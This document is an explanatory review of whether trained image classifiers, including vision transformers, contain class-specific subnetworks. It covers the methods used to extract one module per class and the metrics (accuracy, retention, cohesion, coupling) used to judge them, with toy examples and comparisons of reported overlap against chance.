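# Class-specific subnetworks in trained neural networks: whether they emerge and whether they can be separated out

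## What would count as a class-specific subnetwork?

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. Most current classifiers are neural networks, made of layers of simple numerical parts joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training sets these strengths, called weights, through repeated small corrections on labelled pictures. It produces a single network for all the labels. A class-specific subnetwork is a part of that network that identifies pictures with one label and contributes little to identifying the rest. Whether a network counts as containing one depends largely on the test, and researchers use several tests that can give conflicting results.

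Much of the interest comes from software engineering, where programmers build large programs out of parts that they can reuse, repair or delete separately. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) sought the same benefits for convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters called kernels across the picture. They split these networks into one yes-or-no classifier per class. Their example of a repair is Google Photos, which had tagged a Black woman as a gorilla; Google responded by suppressing the label. With one module per class, a developer could replace the faulty module with one from a better network or delete it, though Pan and Rajan concede that deletion doesn't solve the misclassification. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) treats replacement as a routine upgrade for any class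 that a network recognises badly.

Reuse is the more common motive. In *NeMo*, Bi, Qi and colleagues (2025) propose that someone who needs to recognise only cats and dogs could extract that part of a ten-class network and run it with less computation. Other researchers mainly want to understand the network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) look for parts with separate jobs in the hope that an analyst could study each part and then combine the results.

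### Classifiers and a toy example

*On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier as a function F that maps an image x to C numbers called logits, one for each class. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The image passes through a chain of layers, each a function of the one before, starting with h₀ = x and h₁ = φ₁(h₀) and ending with h_L. The output head then converts h_L into the logits.

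Every number in these intermediate layers is an activation. In the simplest kind of layer, each activation is the output of one neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. A "unit" is the smallest part that a given method can keep or remove, which may be a neuron, a kernel or something larger.

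Two imaginary networks illustrate the later distinctions. Each has six hidden units (units between input and output) and three classes. A unit's activation is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off.

| Hidden units | Separated network: on for | Shared network: on for | Shared network: counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | cat | cat, dog | ship |
| 3 and 4 | dog | cat, ship | dog |
| 5 and 6 | ship | dog, ship | cat |

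In the separated network, each active unit adds 1 to the logit of its own class and has no connection to the other two. A picture of a cat gives the logits 2, 0, 0 for cat, dog and ship. In the shared network, each active unit adds 1 to the logits of both classes in its row and subtracts 1 from the logit of the third. A picture of a cat turns on units 1 to 4 and gives 4, 0, 0. Both networks label every picture correctly, so they can't be told apart by accuracy alone.

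### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies to pictures a design that first succeeded with text. The model cuts a 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, a learned linear map turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. The model adds information about each patch's position and puts an extra token, the class token, at the front. Twelve blocks then process the 197 tokens, and the output head computes the logits from only the class token's final state.

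Each block has two halves. One half, attention, moves information between tokens. ViT-Base has twelve attention heads per block, which run in parallel. Each head computes three shorter lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query.

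The other half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768. These hidden units correspond most closely to the toy network's six.

Neither half overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was already there, through what engineers call a residual connection:

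z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z, and then z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′.

The residual stream is the running sum of the components' contributions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a communication channel that all components share. Because contributions add up, a head in the second block can directly affect the eleventh block, so the parts of a class module need not be in consecutive layers.

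LN in the formula stands for LayerNorm, which rescales each token to a standard spread before attention or the MLP uses it. This complicates any experiment that removes parts of the network. Removing many contributions shrinks the token's values, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller scale and the surviving contributions grow. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, limits this amplification by never letting LayerNorm divide by less than it would in the intact network. Without this limit, a few remaining parts can make up for the missing ones in a way they never do in normal operation.

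The choice of unit matters too. Bi and colleagues considered dividing a vision transformer by attention heads but decided against it because there were too few heads. In their example, which has 96 heads in 12 layers, ten class modules without overlap would get about ten heads each, so each module would have no heads in at least two layers. They divided the model by neurons instead.

### Masks, pruning and ablation

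A mask is a list with a 1 for each unit or weight to keep and a 0 for each one to remove. In an example from Bi and colleagues, a layer has 20 inputs and five neurons. The mask [1, 0, 1, 0, 0] keeps the first and third neurons, which leaves a layer with 20 inputs and two outputs. A class's module is the part of the classifier that the mask for that class keeps.

Pruning means permanently removing weights or units, usually to make a network smaller. Removing units from a transformer requires matching changes elsewhere. The next layer must lose the corresponding inputs, and queries and keys must lose the same dimensions because attention multiplies their entries pairwise. If a residual connection adds two vectors of different lengths, the shorter one must be padded with zeros.

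Ablation tests what a unit does by removing its contribution and seeing what goes wrong. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into that average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the variation. In transformers, zero ablation usually does more damage. The explanation in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) is that even an irrelevant component adds a typical amount to the residual stream, and without it later components can receive inputs unlike any they normally get. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in convolutional networks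 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

In the toy example's shared network, whether units 1 and 3 are enough to sort all three classes depends on the value we give the other four units. If we set those four to zero (zero ablation), the network still classifies cats correctly, but a dog gives logits of 1 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for ship, so cat and dog tie. If we instead set them to their average (mean ablation), which is 2/3 when the classes are equally common, the same dog gives 1 for cat, 2⅓ for dog and ⅓ for ship. The network then classifies cats and ships correctly as well.

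### Four claims about a group of units

Someone who reports a "cat module" may mean that the network's weights fall into groups, that one group is sufficient for recognising cats, that the group is necessary for recognising cats but not other classes, or that it still works when taken out of the network. These claims are independent enough that evidence for one should not be treated as evidence for another.

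Grouping is measured from the weights alone, without running any pictures through the network. Filan and colleagues treat a network as a graph whose points are neurons and whose link strengths are the absolute values of the weights. They look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, and score a split by its n-cut, which adds up the share of each group's link weight that leaves the group. In the separated toy network, every link from a hidden unit to a logit stays within a group of two units and one class. When the shared toy network is split the same way, 12 of its 18 links cross between groups.

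This is structural modularity, meaning separation in the pattern of connections, and it does not determine what the groups do. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built small networks from two densely wired modules with sparse links between them, and gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognise. Specialisation was weak even in networks that scored above 0.4 on a modularity scale with a maximum of 0.5, and it rose sharply only close to that maximum.

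A set of units is sufficient for a class if the network can still recognize the class when everything else is ablated. In work on vision transformers, such a set is called a class circuit. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) require that performance stay within a small tolerance when the computation is restricted to the circuit. They select connections between components, whereas Zhang selects activations. Zhang also requires the circuit to answer "this class or not?" as the full network does, on pictures of both the class and other classes. Testing on other classes is important because a set of units that answered "cat" for every picture would score perfectly on cats.

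Under mean ablation, units 1 and 2 are sufficient for cats in the separated toy network, and units 1 and 3 are sufficient for cats in the shared one. But units 1 and 3 are equally sufficient for dogs and ships, so few people would call them a cat module.

The necessity test does the reverse, ablating the group and keeping the rest. If the group is specific to cats, accuracy on cats should fall while accuracy on dogs and ships holds up. Zeroing units 1 and 2 does this in the separated toy, where a cat now gives 0, 0, 0 and the other classes lose nothing. In the shared toy, zeroing the same units leaves cats tied with ships and dogs tied with ships, and zeroing units 1 and 3 harms no class. Removing a pair of units from the shared toy never harms cats alone.

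This test needs two controls. Removing any large set of units reduces capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and composition. They also ablate the circuits found for other tasks. In their language models, many circuits were necessary for their own task but not specific to it. At the level of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a different search method, the difference was 5.4 points.

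Neuroscientists ask for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the opposite. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this standard to artificial networks, both to individual neurons and to directions that run across many neurons. This kind of separation in what the parts do is called functional modularity. The result still depends on the method of ablation. If units 1 and 2 of the separated toy network are set to their average instead of to zero, a cat gives 2/3, 0, 0 and still counts as a cat, by elimination.

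An extracted module has to work without the rest of the network. Zhang requires less of a class circuit, because the ablated units still supply their average activations. A cat module on its own also has no dog or ship logit to compare with its cat logit. Bi and colleagues therefore attach a new, randomly initialized output head and train the extracted network for several more rounds on the target classes.

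That is acceptable for a developer who wants a small, accurate classifier. But it makes the result weaker evidence about the original network, because the new head may do part of the separating. For example, if units 1 and 3 are extracted from the shared toy network with only their links to the cat logit, they give 2 for a cat and 1 for anything else. Adding a threshold at 1.5 turns them into a perfect cat detector, even though neither unit was specific to cats.

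### Three possible origins

If a group passes one or more of these tests, the separation may have come from ordinary training, from a training loss that rewards separation, or from the search used to find the group.

Ordinary training optimizes only for correct labels, so any division by class that appears results from how networks learn. Researchers need a baseline to show such a division. Filan and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones, and with copies whose weights they shuffle at random within each layer. The shuffled copies show how much grouping would result from the sizes of the weights, regardless of their arrangement.

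A researcher can also encourage separation by adding a term that penalises mixing to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Filan and colleagues did this for the grouping of weights. Bi and colleagues added a term that favours high cohesion (pictures of one class use the same units) and low coupling (different classes use different units). With enough of this pressure, the shared toy network might turn into the separated one. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show how networks organise themselves without the added term.

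The search for a mask can also produce the appearance of structure. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network's weights and then train a mask on one subtask, with a penalty for every weight it keeps. Because the mask is optimised, it can settle on any combination of weights that performs the subtask. On the shared toy, with mean ablation, three such searches could return units 1 and 3 for cat, 2 and 5 for dog, and 4 and 6 for ship. Each pair is sufficient for its class, each keeps a third of the hidden units, and no two pairs overlap. The result would look like a perfect division by class, even though every unit in the network serves every class.

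Zeroing any one of the three pairs exposes this problem, because the network still classifies all three classes correctly. Csordás and colleagues run a similar check by inverting the mask, so that only the rejected weights remain, and testing the network again on both tasks. The concern also applies beyond toy examples. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated a study that had extracted small, readable circuits from language models with very few nonzero weights, and found evidence that the circuits do not match the models' actual computation.

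## How is an already trained classifier cut into one module per class?

The most direct approach starts from a trained classifier and decides, class by class, which parts to keep. The idea of dividing a classifier by class is older. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* (2021) cites Anand and colleagues, who in 1995 changed the training procedure to turn one N-class problem into N two-class problems. *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (Pan and Rajan, 2020) instead cuts up networks that are already trained, and several later methods follow its steps.

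To build a cat module, a program runs training pictures of cats through the network and records how each unit responds. It then scores each unit's relevance, using a measure such as its average activation or the share of cat pictures that activate it. It keeps the units that score above a threshold and removes the rest. Then it runs pictures of other classes and restores some of the removed units, because the module must also recognize pictures that aren't cats. Once every class has a module, the program can recombine them into a full classifier by giving them all the same picture and choosing the class whose module returns the highest score.

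Without the restoring step, a module can end up assigning every input to its own class. In the shared toy network, units 5 and 6 are never on for cats, so the program removes them from the cat module. Suppose the module has two outputs, the cat logit and the average of the other two logits, as in Pan and Rajan's design. A cat still gives 4 against 0, but a dog or a ship now gives 2 against 0, because the removed units were the ones that counted against "cat". The module therefore classifies every input as a cat. If the program restores every unit that is on for dogs or ships, units 5 and 6 both return, and the cat module is the whole network again.

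The same thing happens in the separated toy network. The first step correctly keeps only units 1 and 2, but a dog then gives 0 against 0. Restoring every unit that is on for dogs or ships brings back the other four. A step that restores too many units can therefore hide a division by class that exists.

### Cutting weights in fully connected networks

Pan and Rajan removed individual weights from fully connected networks, in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Their neurons use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so a neuron is either active or silent. The algorithm goes through up to 1,000 pictures of a class and deletes the weights attached to any neuron that is silent for at least one of them. It stops when about a tenth of the weights into the output layer remain, so that the network still works.

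They tried four ways of restoring weights on 16 small networks with one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each. The training data were handwritten digits (MNIST), the letters A to J (EMNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST). One variant restored weights for the other classes first, then made the deletions for the module's own class. This gave the least overlap between modules, but the recombined classifiers averaged only 22.93% accuracy. Seven of the 16 scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The best variant deleted first and restored afterwards, losing an average of 0.29 percentage points of accuracy.

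The final version also merges the outputs for the other nine classes into one and combines the last-layer neurons that serve only those classes. Its average loss was 0.01 points, largely because one EMNIST network gained 3.45 points when it was split into modules. Without that network, the average loss is still only 0.24 points. The average Jaccard index between modules, computed from their weights, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 across networks.

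### Cutting neurons in convolutional and recurrent networks

This procedure does not carry over directly to convolutional networks, because they apply the same kernel at every position in the picture, so deleting a weight from a kernel would change the output everywhere. In their follow-up work, Pan and Rajan left the kernels whole and kept a list, for each class, of the neurons (positions in a layer's output) to set to zero. They also used a more cautious rule than before, removing a neuron only if it is silent for every picture of the class. The restoring step then uses about as many pictures from other classes as from the class itself. With 200 classes and 1,000 pictures of one class, that means five pictures from each of the other 199.

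The tests covered nine combinations of network and data, using residual networks with 21 to 57 convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The recombined modules lost 1.77 points of accuracy on average, though one CIFAR-10 network fell from 85.3% to 78.6%. The average Jaccard index between a module and the whole network was 0.63. Since a module is essentially a subset of the network, this means the modules kept about 63% of it on average. The index doesn't directly measure overlap between modules, but two modules that each keep 63% of a network must share at least 26% of it.

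On Tiny ImageNet, smaller modules also meant a larger loss of accuracy. One version of the method produced modules with an index of 0.30 to 0.43 against the whole network, and the recombined classifiers lost 2.1 to 10.8 points of accuracy. Pan and Rajan's preferred version lost at most 1.1 points, but its modules had an index of 0.71 to 0.75.

*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their previous state back in. Many of these networks use activation functions whose output is rarely exactly zero, so their neurons can't be labelled "active" or "silent". Instead, the program compares a neuron's average absolute activation on examples of the class with its average on other examples, and removes neurons that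 respond less to the class. It stops after removing 20%, because removing more than that damaged the modules.

The experiments covered 60 networks trained on five text datasets, with tasks such as sorting mathematics questions, flagging toxic comments, tagging parts of speech and translating. Using one mask for the whole sequence worked for networks that give a single answer at the end, but lowered accuracy on part-of-speech tagging by 75 to 85 points. A separate mask for each time step reduced that loss to 3.4 points or less, which suggests that the neurons relevant to "verb" depend on where the verb is in the sentence. However, each module then holds a separately edited copy of the recurrent weights for every step. Excluding the translation networks, the average accuracy loss was 0.6 points with the better type of mask for each task.

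Imtiaz and colleagues also report that their modules have a Jaccard index of 0.82 to 0.83 with the whole network, and they call the modules significantly different from it. This is hard to accept, since they themselves treat a high index as a sign of ineffective decomposition. The 20% limit on removal would also produce an index of roughly 0.8 by itself. Two modules that each keep 83% of a network have a Jaccard index of at least 0.66 with each other, whichever parts they keep.

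Other researchers soon pointed out practical limits. *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition* states that the 2020 method does not apply to more complex networks. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, ran Pan and Rajan's published code for convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The original network took 2.2 seconds, while the ten recombined modules took 4,542.6 seconds. Each module still had as many weights as the original, the modules ran one after another, and after every layer the code had to look up which neurons to zero.

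### Searching for the kernels to keep

Removing whole kernels makes a module physically smaller. Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, did this with CNNSplitter, which searches for good masks instead of applying a fixed threshold. One of their networks has 4,224 kernels, so each class has 2⁴²²⁴ possible masks. To narrow the search, CNNSplitter scores each kernel by its summed activation on pictures of the class, groups kernels with similar scores, and keeps or removes each group as a whole.

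A genetic algorithm then improves a population of candidate masks. In each round it selects the best candidates, swaps parts between them and flips some entries at random. It judges candidates in sets of one module per class, using this score:

fitness = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × difference

Accuracy here means the accuracy of the recombined classifier, and difference means one minus the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs of modules. The relevance scores were essential for some networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the search reached 86.07% with grouping by relevance and 27.54% without grouping.

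GradSplitter, the successor that Qi and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the masks by gradient descent, the same kind of repeated small correction that trains the network. Each mask entry is an ordinary number during the search, and the kernel stays if the number is positive. All entries start out positive, so each module begins as the complete network. The search minimises

loss = classification error + β × share of kernels kept,

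with β normally set to 0.1. The loss contains no term for the difference between modules, so any separation comes only from the pressure to be small.

GradSplitter also adds a small output head to each module and trains it along with the mask. Qi and colleagues explain that a masked network for class i tends to give class i the highest logit for every picture. The toy example has the same problem, which Pan and Rajan fixed by restoring old weights, whereas GradSplitter trains new ones. As in NeMo, part of a module's accuracy may therefore come from the new head.

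On four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photos of house numbers, CNNSplitter's modules kept 56.76% of the kernels and lost 2.89 points when recombined. GradSplitter's kept 36.88% and lost 0.58 points. Together, even these smaller modules contain more kernels than the original network. In another test on 60 networks, ten modules run in turn took almost nine times as long as the original network. When run in parallel, they were faster than the original but needed nearly eight times the memory.

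These methods share a limitation when modules from different networks are combined. A module learns to reject other classes from the examples in its own training data, so a CIFAR-10 "cat module" is closer to a module for telling cats from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Pan and Rajan combined ten digit modules with modules for the letters A and B, and the result scored 83.40%, compared with 91.45% for a network trained on all twelve classes. GradSplitter lost less when combining one CIFAR-10 class with one digit, an average of 2.46 points, and Qi and colleagues suggest the same cause for that loss.

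### The module that keeps everything

The accuracy figures above cannot show by themselves that a network has been divided, because undivided copies of a network can match its accuracy. Ten full copies of a ten-class network can serve as the ten modules, with only the cat logit read from the first copy, the dog logit from the second, and so on. Choosing the highest of the ten logits gives exactly the original network's predictions, even though the modules are identical up to the last layer.

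A single copy can also detect its class. For example, the first copy can output "cat" whenever the cat logit is the largest of the ten, so it recognises cats exactly as well as the original.

Qi and colleagues saw this problem when they designed CNNSplitter. They note that keeping all the kernels is the simplest way to raise accuracy, and they included the difference term partly to prevent it. When they raised β to 1.0 in GradSplitter to remove more kernels, the modules that the program selected kept all 4,224. The strong pressure to remove kernels probably ruined accuracy within a single round of training, so the program, which selects for accuracy first, went back to modules from before the cuts. These modules lost only 0.11 points, the smallest loss of the five settings.

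An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without a module size or an overlap. These figures still don't establish whether the recombined modules agree with the original classifier on individual pictures, especially those near the boundary between two classes.

### What the overlap says about ordinary training

Large modules overlap regardless of what they contain, so the high overlap in these studies does not prove that ordinary training mixes the classes together. If two modules each keep a random share p of a network, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). The last column of the table applies this formula to the average module size in each study.

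| Method | What it removes | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Share kept by a module | Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Rajan, fully connected | weights | −0.01 | 66% | 0.49 |
| Pan and Rajan, convolutional | neurons | −1.77 | about 63% | 0.46 |
| Imtiaz and colleagues, recurrent | neurons | −0.6 | about 83% | 0.71 |
| CNNSplitter | groups of kernels | −2.89 | 57% | 0.40 |
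| GradSplitter | kernels | −0.58 | 37% | 0.23 |

For the fully connected networks, where Pan and Rajan did compare modules with each other, the average index was about 0.55. That is only slightly above the 0.49 expected if the method had picked 66% of the weights at random for each class. The comparison is rough because the 66% in the table comes from the nine networks that lost no accuracy. The overlap is weak evidence that classes share machinery, and it doesn't show that they have separate machinery.

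In the variant with the least overlap, the modules of 14 of the 16 networks had an index of 0.14 or less, and all 14 networks scored below 24% after recombination. The other two had indices of 0.45 and 0.54, and accuracies of 96.27% and 83.84%. This pattern may not show that classes need common parts, because Pan and Rajan trace the failures to the order of the steps, which deleted the weights needed to recognise other classes. A better choice of weights might have given both small overlap and high accuracy.

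GradSplitter's modules are much smaller and lose little accuracy, which suggests that some of the overlap was unnecessary. But when ten modules each keep 37% of the kernels, the average kernel still belongs to between three and four modules. The evidence therefore suggests substantial sharing in ordinarily trained networks, but it doesn't show how much of that sharing is necessary. Later methods such as MwT and MODA are designed to reduce sharing during training, and NeMo applies the same approach to vision transformers.

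The sharing may also be uneven across layers. GradSplitter kept more kernels than CNNSplitter in the first six convolutional layers of a CIFAR-10 network and fewer in the last seven, and it lost less accuracy. Qi and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that the first layers detect general features, which could be useful for any class, while the last layers detect features of particular classes. If that is right, a division by class is most likely to be found in the last layers, and an average over the whole network would not show this.

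## What do accuracy, retention, cohesion and coupling measure?

Researchers who split an already trained network into modules mostly report its accuracy and the size of the modules. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added cohesion and coupling, two scores borrowed from software engineering. Its method, MwT, trains a convolutional network so that it can be split by class. NeMo uses the same scores for vision transformers.

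Retention, cohesion and coupling depend on which units count as "used" for a picture. Both methods add a small layer, called a mask generator, beside each layer to be divided. It receives the same input as that layer, averaged over positions, and produces a number from 0 to just under 1 for each of the layer's units. The network multiplies the unit's output by this number, so a 0 switches the unit off for that picture. The units with numbers above 0 form the picture's unit set, S.

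A class module, M, is formally the union of the sets of units used by each training picture of one class, so it includes any unit that even one picture uses. In practice, both methods keep a unit only if more than 90% of the class's pictures use it, because the union would include many stray units.

### The formulas

Accuracy is the fraction of test pictures classified correctly. The modular model is tested as a whole network with its mask generators running, while an extracted module is tested without them. Both methods merge the modules for the classes a user wants, then retrain them with a new output layer.

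Retention is the average size of a module as a share of the network. With C classes and U units in the original network,

retention = (|M₁| + |M₂| + … + |M_C|) / (C × U).

MwT counts kernels and NeMo counts neurons. Either can also count weights, which may give a very different figure.

The other two scores use the Jaccard index, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. For a class with n pictures, cohesion is the average index over all pairs of pictures:

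cohesion = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ J(Sⱼ, Sₖ), summed over all pairs j < k.

Coupling compares the modules of two classes, c and d:

coupling = J(M_c, M_d).

The published figures average cohesion over classes and coupling over pairs of classes.

### A worked example

A hypothetical network has ten hidden units and two classes, cat and dog. Units 1 and 2 each add 1 to the cat logit when they are on, and units 6 and 7 do the same for the dog logit. The other six units don't affect the output.

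| Picture | Units used |
|---|---|
| Cat A | 1, 2, 3 |
| Cat B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Cat C | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Dog A | 3, 6, 7 |
| Dog B | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Dog C | 3, 6, 7, 8 |

The network labels all six pictures correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. The three pairs of cat pictures have indices of 3/4, 3/4 and 3/5, which gives a cohesion of 0.70. The cohesion for the dog pictures is also 0.70.

If a module is the union of its pictures' sets, the cat module is units 1 to 5 and the dog module is units 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. Retention is 50%, and coupling is 2/8, or 0.25. With the 90% threshold, a module keeps only the units that all three of its pictures use, which are 1, 2 and 3 for cats and 3, 6 and 7 for dogs. Retention falls to 30% and coupling to 1/5, or 0.20. The merged module for both classes has five units and still labels every picture correctly, with no further training.

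### How much overlap would chance produce?

Chance makes large modules overlap, and by the same formula it keeps the overlap between small ones low. To derive the formula, suppose that two sets each include any given unit with probability r, independently of each other. The unit is in both sets with probability r² and in at least one with probability 2r − r². The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

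r² / (2r − r²) = r / (2 − r).

The expected index for independent sets is 0.33 when each set contains half of the units, and 0.04 when each contains 8%. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) give the general formula for sets of different sizes in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*. They wanted to test whether two species live in the same places more often than chance would predict. They subtract the expected index from the observed one, so the result is positive when the sets overlap more than independent sets would and negative when they overlap less.

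In the worked example, the threshold lowered coupling from 0.25 to 0.20, but the modules did not become better separated relative to chance. Before the threshold, the larger modules overlapped less than random sets of the same size, which would have a coupling of about 0.33. The smaller modules left after the threshold overlapped about as much as chance would predict, since random sets of their size would have a coupling of about 0.2.

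The same index can therefore mean different things. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares the sets of neurons that help a language model recognise text from different generators. The average index between these sets is only 0.073, but they're so small that chance would give about 0.003, so this is evidence of substantial sharing.

The table makes this comparison for several published results. The first two rows are averages over the same four convolutional networks.

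| Modules | Share of units kept | Reported coupling | Chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSplitter, convolutional | 56.8% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| MwT, convolutional | 14.6% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| MwT, vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 20.5% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| NeMo, vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| NeMo, vision transformer, SVHN | 9.2% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

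Between the first two rows, coupling falls by 0.36 and the chance level falls by 0.32, so about nine-tenths of the improvement is expected from smaller modules alone. Making modules smaller without losing much accuracy is still useful to a developer, but the drop in coupling adds little evidence that the classes have become more separate.

In the last two rows, coupling shows a difference that module size can't explain. NeMo's modules for CIFAR-10 and for house numbers are almost the same size, but the house-number modules overlap far more.

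### Checking NeMo's 0.081

NeMo's coupling of 0.0812 on CIFAR-10, at a retention of 8.03%, is about twice the chance level of 0.042. A neuron in one class's module has about a 15% chance of being in another given class's module, compared with 8% if the modules were random. Coupling also varies between training runs. Bi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.018 across ten runs on SVHN, and the gap of 0.04 between NeMo's coupling and chance on CIFAR-10 is only about twice that.

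This check assumes that both figures describe the same sets of units, which is likely but not certain. Bi and colleagues define a module as a union but report retention with the 90% threshold. They also report that merged modules for two CIFAR-10 classes keep 18.80% of the neurons, but two modules of 8.03% can cover at most 16.06%. Some of the gap might arise because the two-class figure is an average over ten random choices of classes, or the two figures might count different sets.

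Averaging retention over layers also makes the formula underestimate the chance level whenever retention differs between layers in the same way for every class. For example, if a network has two equal layers and every module keeps all of the first and a random tenth of the second, average retention is 55%, for which the formula gives 0.38. The actual expected index is about 0.85, because the modules all share the first layer.

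Modest differences in retention between blocks could explain NeMo's result. If one of eleven blocks kept a third of its neurons and the other ten kept 5.5% each, average retention would still be 8.03%, but random modules would have an index of about 0.087, slightly more than the reported coupling. The CIFAR-10 figure is therefore compatible with modules that overlap no more than random ones, but it isn't evidence that they overlap less.

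The baseline also depends on how researchers build the sets. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) compares what remains after subtracting one mask from another. If each mask keeps a share p of the parameters, each remainder contains p(1 − p) of them, so p(1 − p) replaces p in the formula.

Some researchers define overlap differently. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, which introduces the method MODA, divides the number of weights that two modules share by the number of weights in the whole network. For one CIFAR-10 network, it reports a module size of 2.7% and an overlap of 1.4%. Two modules therefore typically share about half of their weights, a Jaccard index of roughly 0.35.

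### Retention and the layers left whole

A retention figure can leave out part of the network. Bi and colleagues keep the first of the transformer's twelve blocks whole in every module, but their reported neuron retention of 8.03% covers only the other eleven. The first block alone contains 8.3% of the neurons. Including it raises retention to about 15.7%, and it raises coupling from 0.08 to about 0.43 because every module shares that block.

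Weight retention does cover all twelve blocks, and for the two-class CIFAR-10 modules it is 12.04%. This is lower than the neuron retention of 18.80% because a weight is kept only if the units at both its ends are kept. If a layer keeps 19% of the units at each end, it keeps only about 3.5% of its weights. The untouched first block accounts for roughly 8 of the 12 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the weights in such a module were never candidates for removal.

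The gap can be larger in convolutional networks. Qi and colleagues report that MwT's modules keep 17.28% of the kernels in a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10. But MwT does not divide the fully connected layers near the output, which hold more than half of the network's weights. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* reports that MwT's modules contain 52.2% of all the network's weights on average.

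### Accuracy after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a poorly chosen module accurate. After a few rounds of fine-tuning, MwT's merged modules for VGG16 were between 90.9% and 99.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 tasks with two to ten classes. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* repeated the experiment without fine-tuning and found an average accuracy of 47.9%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. It argues that retraining "conceals the actual quality" of the modules.

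The low accuracy could result from how the modules are extracted, even if they retain what they need to recognise their classes. During training, the mask generators scaled every kernel's output by a number below 1. Extraction removes the generators, so the remaining kernels produce larger outputs than the next layer was trained on. Fine-tuning may correct this mismatch or teach the module something new, and accuracy afterwards doesn't distinguish the two.

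Even training only the output head can make up for much of the damage from pruning. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed whole layers without regard to class and then trained only the head, on 12 datasets. A standard vision transformer tolerated moderate pruning that had been catastrophic without head training, and in several cases a pruned model outperformed the unpruned one.

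Fine-tuning can also change what the units do. Zhang fine-tuned the vision transformer DeiT-III so gently that its accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 83.0%, but by one measure, single neurons in block 11 became worse at discriminating, with an effect size of −2.29. Pruning 70% of the weights had an effect size of +0.65. Overlap or specialisation measured after fine-tuning may therefore describe a different network from the one that was divided.

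The missing control is a set of random modules. For ordinary pruning, *The Effects of Grouped Structural Global Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2025) includes such a baseline, which drops groups of neurons at random and then fine-tunes the rest. For class modules, each random module should keep the same number of units in each layer as the real one and receive the same new head and training. Only the difference in accuracy between the real and random modules would be evidence for the mask.

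### Cohesion and the mask generator

Cohesion is high whenever a network uses nearly all its units for every picture. If each picture used a random 90% of the units, cohesion would be about 0.82. Qi and colleagues found that their ordinarily trained VGG16 had high cohesion and high coupling throughout training because it used most kernels for every picture. When Bi and colleagues applied NeMo to DETR, a transformer that locates objects in pictures, cohesion was 0.9990 and coupling was 0.7801.

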